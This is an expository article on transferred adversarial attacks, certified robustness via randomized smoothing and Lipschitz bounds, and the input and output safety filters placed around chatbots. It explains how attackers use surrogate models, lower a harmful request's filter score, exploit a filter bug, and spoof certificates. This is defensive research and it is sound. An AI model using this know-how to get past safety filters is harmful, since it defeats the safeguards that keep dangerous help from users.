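# Transferred adversarial attacks against certified classifiers, white-box-tested defences and deployed safety filters

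## Classifiers, adversarial inputs and safety filters

A transferred adversarial attack is built on one machine-learning model and then used against another. The attacker alters an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, until a model they can inspect mislabels it. They then submit the altered input to a model they cannot inspect, which quite often makes the same kind of mistake. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early examples of such inputs to spam filters in 2004 and image-recognition networks in 2013. The research on image networks also showed that these inputs carry over from one network to another.

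Companies now put classifiers around chatbots to block dangerous requests, and these classifiers are also targets for adversarial inputs. Developers of image classifiers and of chatbot filters both describe their systems as robust, but they rely on very different kinds of evidence. How well each kind supports a claim of robustness to transferred attacks depends on how a few terms are defined.

### Scores, thresholds and altered inputs

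A classifier computes scores for an input and uses them to choose a label. An image network with a hundred possible labels computes a hundred scores from the pixel values and picks the label with the highest score. With only two labels, one score and a threshold are enough. For example, a spam filter might give each email a score between 0 and 1 and discard everything above 0.9. Training determines the scores, but whoever runs the filter chooses the threshold and can change it without retraining.

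An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it. The definition needs a limit on the alteration, because an attacker who can change anything could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the usual condition that the altered input x′ must lie within a small distance ε of the original x and be misclassified. This assumes that such a small change doesn't affect the true label. All the altered inputs within the limit make up the perturbation set, and a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies that set.

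Researchers mostly use two distances for images. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Limits on these distances allow quite different changes. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels consists of 268,203 numbers, each between 0 and 1. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) used an ℓ∞ limit of 16/256 in its experiments, which lets the attacker shift every number by about 6 percent of its range. Shifting them all that far produces an ℓ2 distance of about 32. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is far tighter overall, but it lets the attacker move one number halfway across its range if the others stay unchanged.

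A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nothing lies halfway between two tokens, so text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Perturbation sets for text are therefore defined by the number of edits, such as all texts that differ from the original in at most k tokens, or all texts made by adding up to k tokens. These sets are finite but enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to add twenty tokens to the end of a request. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, and NIST lists respecting meaning as one of the main difficulties of adversarial text. Adding the single token "not" can reverse a sentence, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while replacing every word, so a guarantee for twenty added tokens does not cover most paraphrases.

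A real attacker need not stay within the set of changes that the defender chose. Tramèr and colleagues took two classifiers of handwritten digits that had held up well against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, rotated the digits by 20 degrees, and ran the same attack. Accuracy fell to 65 percent, though rotation alone caused errors on fewer than 5 percent of digits. When they also flipped five random pixels per image, accuracy fell below 50 percent. Carlini and colleagues concede that such distance limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because a classifier that fails within a small, well-defined set will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

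### What the attacker knows

In a white-box test, the testers know the model's parameters and its defence, so they can compute gradients, which show how to change each part of the input to push the model towards an error fastest. Few outside attackers know this much about a commercial system. Testers still assume that attackers do because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence should hold up even when the enemy knows how it works.

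An attacker with black-box access doesn't know the model's parameters and can, at most, send inputs and see outputs. If the system returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by altering the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker has to search along the boundary where the label changes, which takes more queries, though NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

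An attacker may also avoid querying the target by working on a surrogate model, which they can inspect and use in its place. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of transfer between image classifiers, assumes full access to one or more surrogates and no queries to the target while building the attack. Tramèr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training procedure, but not its parameters, and who trains their own model on similar data. They also define a stronger attacker who queries the target first and trains the surrogate on its answers. Both produce a transferred attack, one built on a surrogate and then applied to a different target. If the attacker makes no queries while building the attack, the defender cannot interrupt that work by limiting queries or banning suspicious accounts, because it happens on somebody else's computer.

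Much real testing falls between these levels. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested that model's filters with "grey box" access. Its testers could see the filter's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and its verdict on each attempt as they went, none of which is available to ordinary customers.

### A proof, a failed white-box attack, a failed black-box attack

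When a paper or company calls a classifier robust, it may mean that someone proved a property of the classifier, that testers with full knowledge of it attacked it and failed, or only that outsiders with little knowledge of it attacked it and failed. People often confuse these claims.

A certificate is a proof that a classifier assigns the same label to every input in a specified perturbation set around a given input. Failed attacks, however many, do not provide this proof. A certification method bounds how much the classifier's scores could vary across the set, using either the network's parameters or, in randomized smoothing, the classifier's outputs on many noisy copies of the original input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate for the specified set.

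To illustrate what testing can miss, Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker may find it in an afternoon because they do not search at random.

Proofs and attacks bound the same unknown quantity from opposite sides. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, a certificate covers 600 of those, and the best attack anyone has tried breaks 200 of the 900. The number of images that no alteration within the set can break then lies somewhere between 600 and 700:

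certified accuracy (60%) ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack (70%)

A better attack can lower a classifier's measured accuracy under attack, and a better proof can raise its certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, so reporting the measured accuracy as the true one can overstate robustness.

A failed white-box attack can still be strong evidence of robustness if the testers tried hard and used an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues hold that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. The implication holds because an attacker who knows everything about a system can do whatever a less informed attacker can. However, a defence can pass a white-box test without being robust. Some defences suffer from gradient masking, which hides useful gradients from an attack without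 removing the adversarial examples, so a white-box attack may fail where a transferred attack succeeds. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend a transfer test even when white-box results look good.

A failed black-box attack shows only that particular people, with a particular budget and particular access, found no successful attack. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to attackers who do not know a defence is in place an "absolute bare-minimum". Tramèr and colleagues consider black-box security in general a reasonable and more tractable goal for deployed models. Both views are defensible, provided that any claim of security specifies the attacker it covers.

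### Filters around a language model

A safety filter is a classifier that checks the requests sent to a language model (an input filter) or the model's answers (an output filter) and blocks those it labels harmful. Many filters are guard models, which are language models trained for this task.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a typical layout, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The input filter scores the whole request. After each token the model writes, the output filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

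A student might ask for help with a chemistry exercise. The input filter returns a low score, perhaps 0.02 against a threshold of 0.5, and the request goes through to the model. The output filter's score stays low as the model writes its answer, and the student never notices the filters.

If someone asks how to produce a chemical weapon and the input filter scores the request at 0.97, the system blocks it before it reaches the model. If the filter wrongly scores it at 0.3, the model receives it but may still refuse, because developers also train models to refuse such requests. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, counts blocks by the system separately from refusals written by the model. If the model starts to answer, the output filter's score should rise as the text becomes more specific, until the system cuts it off, so the request succeeds only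 if both filters and the model's refusal training fail.

How the layers are connected also matters. When Sharma and colleagues tested their filters, they received one report that looked like a complete break, but a software error had let participants read up to 128 tokens after the output filter flagged the answer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate filters with one that judges the answer together with the request. To reduce computation, they then added a first classifier that takes less compute to run. It screens all traffic and, in one version, passes about a tenth of it to a more accurate classifier. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations on sensitive topics and a slower reasoning model to decide what to block.

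Attacking a filtered chatbot is harder than getting an image misclassified, because the altered request must pass the filters and still draw a useful answer from the model behind them. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two attacks of a type that had got past the earlier filters reduced the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and to 49 percent under the other. The gap between the two worried them, since it suggests that attackers can find methods that reduce accuracy less.

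Test results also depend on which safety layers were switched on. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which tried to talk the model out of its safety training, were run without the production filters, so they measure only the model's own refusals.

### Counting successes and mistakes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated scoring rule. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of these rates are unsound because studies differ in who or what judges an answer harmful and in how they combine the results of repeated attempts. The method of combining attempts can greatly change the result on its own. For example, an attack with a 1 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least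 once in 100 attempts.

Two figures for the robustness of Anthropic's original pairing of input and output filters differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Cunningham and colleagues tested their own implementation of the design and counted 13 serious breaks in 695,000 queries, or about 0.002 percent. They counted a break only when one attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and they divided by every query the testers sent.

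Filters also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. A false positive is a harmless request or answer that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. A successful attack deliberately produces a false negative. On a test set that OpenAI made deliberately hard, the GPT-5.6 filters caught 94.8 percent of the biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity cases, so their false-negative rates were about 5 and 19 percent. The rates would be different on ordinary traffic.

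Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests and blocks more harmless ones. The second effect soon dominates, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A filter that catches 95 percent of the harmful ones stops 950. If it also blocks 0.38 percent of the harmless ones, the rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured on Claude's live traffic, it turns away about 38,000, or forty for every harmful request it stops. At 0.05 percent, it turns away about 5,000. Many of the people affected have good reasons to ask. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's safety checks will sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

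Developers tend to fix the false-positive rate first and then see how much protection they can get at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the filters would refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. A threshold chosen this way must be higher than the scores of ordinary chemistry questions, so an attacker only needs to lower a harmful request's score into the same range.

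## What a certificate guarantees against transferred attacks

A certificate covers every altered input in its perturbation set, however an attacker found it. It therefore applies to attacks built on a surrogate model and to attacks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas testers can report only on the attacks they tried. Current methods work only for rather small perturbation sets, and a certificate guarantees nothing about inputs outside its set.

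### Every input in the set, whatever its origin

Let g be a classifier, x an input and S(x) the perturbation set around x. The classifier is robust at x if

g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ in S(x)

and a certificate is a proof of that statement for a given g, x and S. A classifier can be robust at x without anyone being able to prove it, which is why Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, treat certified robustness as the stronger condition. In most work on images, S(x) is a ball, meaning all inputs within some ℓ2 distance of x, and that distance is the certified radius.

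Suppose an attacker uses a surrogate h, with unlimited computation, to turn x into an altered input x′. If x′ lies in S(x), the certificate guarantees that g gives it the same label as x. This guarantee doesn't depend on h, so it holds however closely h resembles g, and even if the attacker has g's own parameters. *RRISE* (2026) likewise states that the guarantee holds for any perturbation within the radius, "no matter its source".

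The same reasoning proves that certified accuracy is at most true robust accuracy, which is at most accuracy under attack. On a labelled test set, certified accuracy is the fraction of inputs that g labels correctly and that have a certificate covering the set S around them. True robust accuracy is the fraction for which g gives the correct label to every input in S. Accuracy under attack is the fraction for which g gives the correct label to the altered input that one particular attack picks from S. Every input that counts towards the first fraction also counts towards the second, because a correct label that stays constant over S is correct everywhere in S. Every input that counts towards the second also counts towards the third, because the attack's pick is in S.

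A transferred attack can lower measured accuracy towards the certified accuracy, but not below it. If measured accuracy did fall below, there would be a mistake in the proof or the code, so a transfer test is also an easy way to catch a broken certificate. This holds only if both figures refer to the same classifier, inputs and set of allowed perturbations.

Those conditions are easy to miss in practice. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy with measured robustness to attacks transferred from a decision-tree surrogate. Measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every case, by up to 30 percentage points. But the attacks could change every feature by up to ε, an ℓ∞ limit, while the certificates covered an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. With 16 features, changing each by 0.15 gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.6, four times the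 certified radius. The attack was also measured only on inputs the classifier had labelled correctly, whereas certified accuracy normally counts every test input. The paper fairly calls the comparison a consistency check, not a proof. It attributes the wide margin to conservative statistics, but a weak attack would produce the same margin, and this one did poorly even though it could make larger changes than the certificates covered.

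### Bounding how fast the scores can change

One way to prove robustness is to limit how steeply the classifier's scores can rise or fall. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K × d. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a score f(x). To change the label, an attacker has to bring the score to zero, which requires moving the input by at least |f(x)|/K, so that distance is a certified radius. With more than two labels, Hu and colleagues repeat the calculation against each rival label and keep the smallest radius.

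A useful K is hard to find for a deep network. The product of the layers' constants is always a valid bound, but it can be very loose. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give K = 1,024, and a score of 0.8 then certifies a radius of only about 0.0008. If every layer has a constant of 1, the same score certifies a radius of 0.8. Hu and colleagues therefore build their network from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and from other operations that never enlarge a distance. The resulting certificates are deterministic, but the restrictions make it harder for the network to learn the task.

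### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took a different approach that does not use the network's internals. They start with any classifier f, the base classifier, and use its behaviour under random noise to define a new classifier g, to which the certificates apply.

The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the label that the base classifier f is most likely to return when random noise is added to x. Each pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Running f on many noisy copies of x and counting each answer as a vote gives an estimate of the most likely label.

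A certificate takes more care, because the exact vote shares are unknown. Cohen and colleagues draw 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label, A, and then 100,000 fresh ones to estimate its share. From that count they compute pA, a lower confidence bound. The method guarantees that the true share is at least pA, except with a probability of at most 0.1 percent. They also need pB, an upper bound on the share of the runner-up. The label A then holds for every input at an ℓ2 distance of less than

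R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set pB to 1 − pA, as if all the other votes went to a single rival class. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) equals −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). If pA is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

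The radius grows with the noise level and with the winning class's share of the vote, but more noise also tends to lower that share because it makes the copies harder to recognise. An ordinary network does badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on them.

### Why the label cannot change within the radius

The proof is short for two labels, A and B. Suppose f returns A on a share pA of the noisy copies of x, with pA above one half. An attacker shifts the input by δ, which has ℓ2 length d. The noisy copies are now centred on x + δ, and for the prediction to remain A, f must return A on more than half of them too.

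Only f's vote share at x is known, so Cohen and colleagues ask which classifier with that share would lose the most votes for A when the input moves by δ. This worst classifier assigns A to the points where copies of x are most likely to land relative to copies of x + δ. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio between those likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it falls steadily with that distance. The worst classifier therefore labels everything A up to some distance along δ and everything B beyond it, which makes its boundary flat and perpendicular to δ. The argument resembles the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics about telling two distributions apart.

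The rest is arithmetic. Along the direction of δ, the noise is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For copies of x to land on A's side with probability pA, the wall must stand at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The attacker's move brings the input closer to the wall by d, which leaves A with a vote share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

This share exceeds one half exactly when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). Every other classifier with the same share for A at x gives A at least as large a share after the move, so A remains the majority class for every move shorter than σΦ⁻¹(pA).

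With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.90, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If the attacker moves the input by 0.5, A's worst-case share of the votes is Φ(1.28 − 1), about 0.61, and A still wins. At a distance of 0.64, the worst case is an even split. At 1.0 it is Φ(1.28 − 2), about 0.24, so a classifier with the same votes at x could have changed its label. A tighter bound on the runner-up, with pB = 0.05 instead of 0.10, would increase the radius to about 0.73.

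None of these steps depends on what the attacker knows or how the network is designed. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) restates the result as bounds on the vote share that depend only on the original share and the distance. At a distance of 0.5, the bound is 0.61 whether the attacker has all of the network's parameters or only a surrogate.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius cannot be enlarged using the vote shares alone. For any larger move, some base classifier matches those vote shares but gives a different smoothed label after the move. The classifier in the proof has a flat decision boundary, and real networks are usually less unfavourable. An attack that moves the input beyond the radius may therefore succeed or fail, and the certificate does not show how likely either outcome is.

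### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so random guesses would be right 0.1 percent of the time. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49 percent at radius 0.5 and 12 percent at radius 3.0, on a sample of 500 of its photographs. The noise also reduced the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered photographs, to 67 percent for the one behind the 49 percent figure and 44 percent for the one behind the 12 percent figure, which used four times as much noise.

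Much of the progress since then has come from cleaning the noisy copies before classifying them. The proof makes no assumptions about f, so f can consist of a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is usually a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that such a denoiser misestimates the noise and produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They retrained the classifier on especially bad cases and reached 74 percent at radius 0.5, 64 percent at 1.0 and 29 percent at 3.0. These appear to be the highest published ImageNet figures at those radii, but they were measured on only 100 photographs.

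*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trained a single network to cope with the noise and classify in one pass. On 500 photographs, the network reached 64.0 percent at radius 0.5, 51.2 percent at 1.0 and 25.0 percent at 2.5. The choice of photographs alone makes a score of 74 percent on 100 photographs uncertain by about nine points either way, and a score of 64 percent on 500 by about four. The ten-point lead at radius 0.5 could therefore be much smaller if both methods were tested on the same photographs.

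Certificates without sampling remain weaker on this dataset. Hu and colleagues trained networks with up to two billion parameters and certified 22.4 percent at radius 1.0, compared with 14.2 percent for an earlier network of the same general type. At the smaller radius of 36/255, about 0.14, they certified 41.2 percent.

| Source | Guarantee | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
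| Cohen and colleagues | 99.9% confidence | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Lei and colleagues | 99.9% confidence | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 99.9% confidence | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| Hu and colleagues | no sampling error | – | 22.4% | – | – |

A row in such a table may combine results from more than one classifier. Cohen and colleagues picked the best noise level for each radius, and the figures of Hedayatnia and colleagues come from one classifier at radii up to 1.5 and a noisier one beyond. An operator has to choose a noise level. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) try to make that choice less restrictive by using a separate smoothed model to pick the noise level for each image. The proof still holds if the chosen level is constant throughout the certified ball, so they certify both the noise level and the label, and use the smaller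 of the two radii. They report gains on ImageNet of 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 percent at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the second model increased computation by about 60 percent.

The certified radii in the table are small compared with the changes that transferred attacks make in practice. An ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to shift one pixel value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. Tramèr and colleagues allowed a distance of about 32 in their experiments, more than ten times the largest radius in the table. If an attack changes every value in a picture of 299 by 299 pixels equally, a certificate of radius 3.0 covers only about 1.5 steps out of 255 per value. A smoothed classifier has no guarantee against attacks beyond its certified radius, and only experiments can show how it fares against them.

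Certified accuracy is also an average over test images. An attacker who can choose which photograph to alter will pick one without a certificate, and even at radius 0.5 the best result leaves about a quarter of the photographs uncertified.

### Sampling error, rounding and mistakes in the code

The proof uses the true vote shares, but a computer can only estimate them by counting votes over a finite number of copies. Suppose A wins 90 percent of the votes at σ = 0.5. If that were the true share, the radius would be 0.64. With 100,000 copies, the lower confidence bound on the share is about 0.897, which reduces the radius to 0.63. With 1,000 copies, the bound is about 0.867 and the radius is 0.56. Even a unanimous vote certifies a limited radius, because the sample might have missed some disagreement. At σ = 0.5, the maximum is about 1.9 with 100,000 copies and 1.23 with 1,000.

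Processing these copies takes time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and *RRISE* puts the time needed to certify the 50,000 photographs in the usual test set at over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Newer hardware and models have changed these times a good deal. Lei and colleagues certified a photograph in 6 seconds with 10,000 copies and one of their smaller models, while a diffusion-based method they tested for comparison took 52 minutes.

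The chance of error applies to each run. At 0.1 percent, a service that certified a million inputs a day could issue up to a thousand false certificates a day on average. The chances of error also add up when a method has several random steps, so Sun and colleagues split the permitted 0.1 percent between choosing the noise level and choosing the label.

A service that only needs a label can use far fewer copies and abstain when the vote is close. With 100 copies, the classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12 percent of ordinary photographs, and with 10,000 it abstained on 1 percent. An attacker can raise that rate without leaving the certified ball, because a move just short of the radius may bring the vote close to an even split, and the system then often abstains. The certificate still holds because g's label has not changed, but it does not guarantee that a vote with few copies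 will return a label.

Rounding can also make a certificate wrong, because proofs use real numbers while computers store numbers to a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216. If rounding makes a computed radius slightly too large, a thin shell of inputs counts as certified even though the label changes there. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a search that found adversarial examples inside the certified radius, both for linear classifiers and for neural networks that had passed formal verification. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) dealt with the same weakness.

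*Getting a-Round Guarantees* remedies rounding error by carrying an upper and a lower limit through every calculation and always rounding outwards. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) points out that rounding occurs in both the certifier's arithmetic and the network's. Its check uses the network's Lipschitz constant in exact arithmetic and separately bounds how far the floating-point outputs can differ from the exact ones at any input within the radius. This stricter check caused little loss of certified accuracy except on the CIFAR-10 models.

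Rounding failures invalidate the proof, but they probably matter less for transferred attacks than for white-box ones. The attacker has to find an input in a region so thin that its edges may differ only in the last few digits, and a surrogate whose boundary differs even slightly from the target's gives little information about where that region is.

A mistake in the proof can leave a certificate's radius unsupported. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) audits AuditVotes, a smoothing method with public code that discards some of the noisy copies and counts votes among the rest. AuditVotes' main theorem computes the radius from the winner's share of the kept copies. Its proof instead uses the probability that a copy is both kept and votes for the winner, and applies the standard Gaussian smoothing argument, whose worst case is a flat decision boundary, to that joint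 probability. Suppose the method draws 2,000 copies, keeps 1,000 and finds 900 votes for A. The share among the kept copies is 90 percent, which would give a substantial radius, but the joint share is 45 percent, which certifies nothing. The standard argument limits how much an attacker can change a single probability under Gaussian noise. It does not cover the share among kept copies, which is a ratio of two such probabilities, because the attacker can change which copies are kept as well as how they vote.

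### Beyond the radius

Cohen and colleagues attacked their own smoothed ImageNet classifier to see how it performed beyond its certified radius. They took photographs that it had labelled correctly and certified at some radius R, and used white-box attacks to search for adversarial examples at greater distances. They found them for 17 percent of the photographs within 1.5R and for 53 percent within 2R, so the classifier often held up somewhat beyond the guarantee. A transferred attack at the same distances could do no better than the best possible white-box attack, but how much worse it would do has to be measured.

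Publishing the certified radius may help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents attacks that use a classifier's certificates to find smaller adversarial changes. A certificate rules out adversarial examples within its radius, so the attacker can skip that region. The paper suggests that keeping certificates private would make attacks harder, but acknowledges that a motivated attacker could still develop a surrogate model. A surrogate can't produce a successful attack within the certified radius, but it may help the attacker modestly, by estimating that radius.

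An attacker can also move an image outside the certified ball by changing the lighting or by rotating the image, as Tramèr and colleagues did with handwritten digits. Certificates for text have the same kind of limit because they cover only a set of permitted edits.

### A constant label can be a wrong one

If g already mislabels x, a certificate at x proves that it mislabels everything nearby too. Certified accuracy doesn't count such cases, because researchers compute it on labelled test images and count only those that g classifies correctly. A deployed system has no known labels to check against, and if it reports a radius, users may be tempted to read a large one as a sign that the label is right.

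The certified radius guarantees only that the system gives the same label to every image within that distance of the one it received. Suppose the system receives x′, an altered version of some original x, and certifies the label "dog" within 0.6. If x lies within 0.6 of x′, the system would have labelled x "dog" too, so the alteration did not change the label. If the attacker moved the image by more than 0.6, the certificate does not establish how the system would have labelled x. So if the system would have labelled the original correctly, a certified wrong label on the altered image means that the alteration was larger than the certified radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn about the gap between what certificates deliver and what users expect from the word "guaranteed".

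Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed how an attacker can exploit that gap. With full access to the classifier, they searched for alterations that would make it misclassify an image and still issue a certificate. The alterations were large in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, but smooth and without strong colour shifts, so the image still looked natural. On CIFAR-10, the spoofed certificates had larger radii on average than the genuine ones (0.65 compared with 0.47 at σ = 0.5).

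The ImageNet results were weaker than the paper's general description suggests. Altered images had a slightly larger mean radius than unaltered images at σ = 0.25 (0.31 against 0.30), but a much smaller one at σ = 1.0 (0.64 against 1.04). To save computation, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet, so trying more might have given better results.

They also attacked classifiers whose ℓ∞ certificates come from bounding the possible values layer by layer through the network. At a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the larger networks gave certified wrong labels to about 33 percent of the attack images, slightly more than the roughly 29 percent of natural images to which they gave certified correct labels.

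Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, asked whether the alterations had to be so large. They too had full access, including the noise level, and they changed only the parts of each picture that mattered most to the classifier. They attacked a single smoothed network, a smoothed group of three networks, and DensePure, which puts a diffusion denoiser in front of the classifier. For each model and noise level, they took 100 ImageNet photographs that the system had labelled correctly and certified, and allowed ℓ2 changes of 2 to 10.

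In one example from Vo and colleagues, the original photograph had a genuine certificate of radius 0.40. A change of length 4 gave it a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23, while the method of Ghiasi and colleagues needed a change of length 13.28 for a radius of 1.14. A radius of 1.23 is the largest that the 1,000 noisy copies used by Vo and colleagues can certify at σ = 0.5, and it requires all of them to be classified with the wrong label.

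Against the group of three networks at σ = 0.25, the new attack succeeded on nearly all photographs when any wrong outcome counted as success, and the older attack on about 40 percent. This count is generous because it includes abstentions and every other case in which the system failed to certify the original label. Under a stricter test, which required a certificate for one particular wrong label, the new attack succeeded on over 80 percent of photographs and the older one on just over 20 percent. Success rates fell at higher noise levels. Against DensePure at σ = 0.25, success with any wrong outcome ranged from 30 to 100 percent depending on the permitted change. Vo and colleagues judged this type of defence the most effective of those they tried.

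Attacks that did not produce a wrong label often made the system abstain, which also counts as a success against a service that has to return an answer. When attacks on the single network at σ = 0.5 aimed for a particular wrong label, with changes of length 2, the system abstained on 84 percent of the photographs.

Neither team claims to have found a flaw in the mathematics. Ghiasi and colleagues describe the statement behind a spoofed certificate as "still technically correct", and Vo and colleagues write that their attack "does not invalidate the certificates produced". Certified accuracy on the original test images is unchanged. The attacks refute only the use of a certificate as evidence that a label is right, which was never part of the definition.

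Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often images built to spoof certificates on a surrogate also spoof them on another classifier. Such images might transfer better than ordinary adversarial examples, because an image must keep its wrong label under heavy noise to earn a large radius, which might make it depend less on one network's peculiarities. But transfer could also be poor, because two smoothed classifiers may have quite different decision boundaries, especially if only one of them uses a denoiser. The three defences that Vo and colleagues attacked could be used to test this directly, by building the images against one, submitting them to the other two, and counting how many receive both a wrong label and a certificate.

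## How white-box tests can overstate robustness

Tramèr and colleagues found that transferred attacks fooled two ImageNet classifiers more often than white-box attacks did. The white-box attacks should have succeeded at least as often, since an attacker with full access to a classifier can also build a surrogate. An Inception v3 network mislabelled 26.6 percent of photographs under a white-box attack and 36.3 percent when the same attack was transferred from another network, Inception v4. For an Inception ResNet v2 network, the error rates were 21.4 percent under the white-box attack and 31.0 percent under the transferred one.

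Both networks had undergone adversarial training, which means they had learned partly from adversarial examples with correct labels. They mislabelled 22.0 and 19.8 percent of unaltered photographs. The white-box attack raised these error rates by only about 5 and 2 percentage points, which made the defence look almost complete, but the transferred attack raised them by about 14 and 11. Kurakin and colleagues, who had trained the Inception v3 network, had concluded from similar white-box results that it would also be robust to transferred attacks.

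### One attack and the worst attack

"White-box robustness" can mean that no input in the perturbation set changes the label, or that one attack with full access to the model failed to find such an input. Only the first meaning guarantees that a transferred attack confined to that set will fail. As with the certified classifiers, accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so accuracy under a transferred attack can be lower or higher than under the white-box attack.

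Suppose that adversarial examples exist for 700 of 1,000 photographs. A white-box attack might find them for 270 and a transferred attack for 360. Both fall far short of the worst case of 700, which the best possible white-box attack would reach. The white-box attack finds fewer because it makes poor use of its access to the model.

The attack in these experiments computes the gradient only once, at the original photograph, and then shifts every pixel value by the full 16/256 in the direction that should make the network favour the label it considers least likely. It assumes that the slope at the photograph stays the same over the whole distance, as it would if the network were linear. Kurakin and colleagues had used the same attack to produce the training examples, because stronger attacks take many gradient computations per image and ImageNet is large.

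### How training can spoil the gradient

Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on the correct label y. Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that make the following quantity small on average over the training images:

max L(x + δ, y; θ), over all permitted changes δ

Finding this maximum is too expensive, so single-step training uses the loss at one point instead:

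L(x + δ₁(θ), y; θ)

Here δ₁(θ) is the change that the single-step attack proposes, which depends on θ because the attack computes it from the network's own gradient. Training can therefore make this loss small in two ways. It can lower the loss across the whole perturbation set, which makes the network robust, or it can alter the gradient so that δ₁ barely raises the loss. In the second case, the training loss is just as low, but the maximum loss over the perturbation set stays high. Tramèr and colleagues call this outcome a degenerate minimum.

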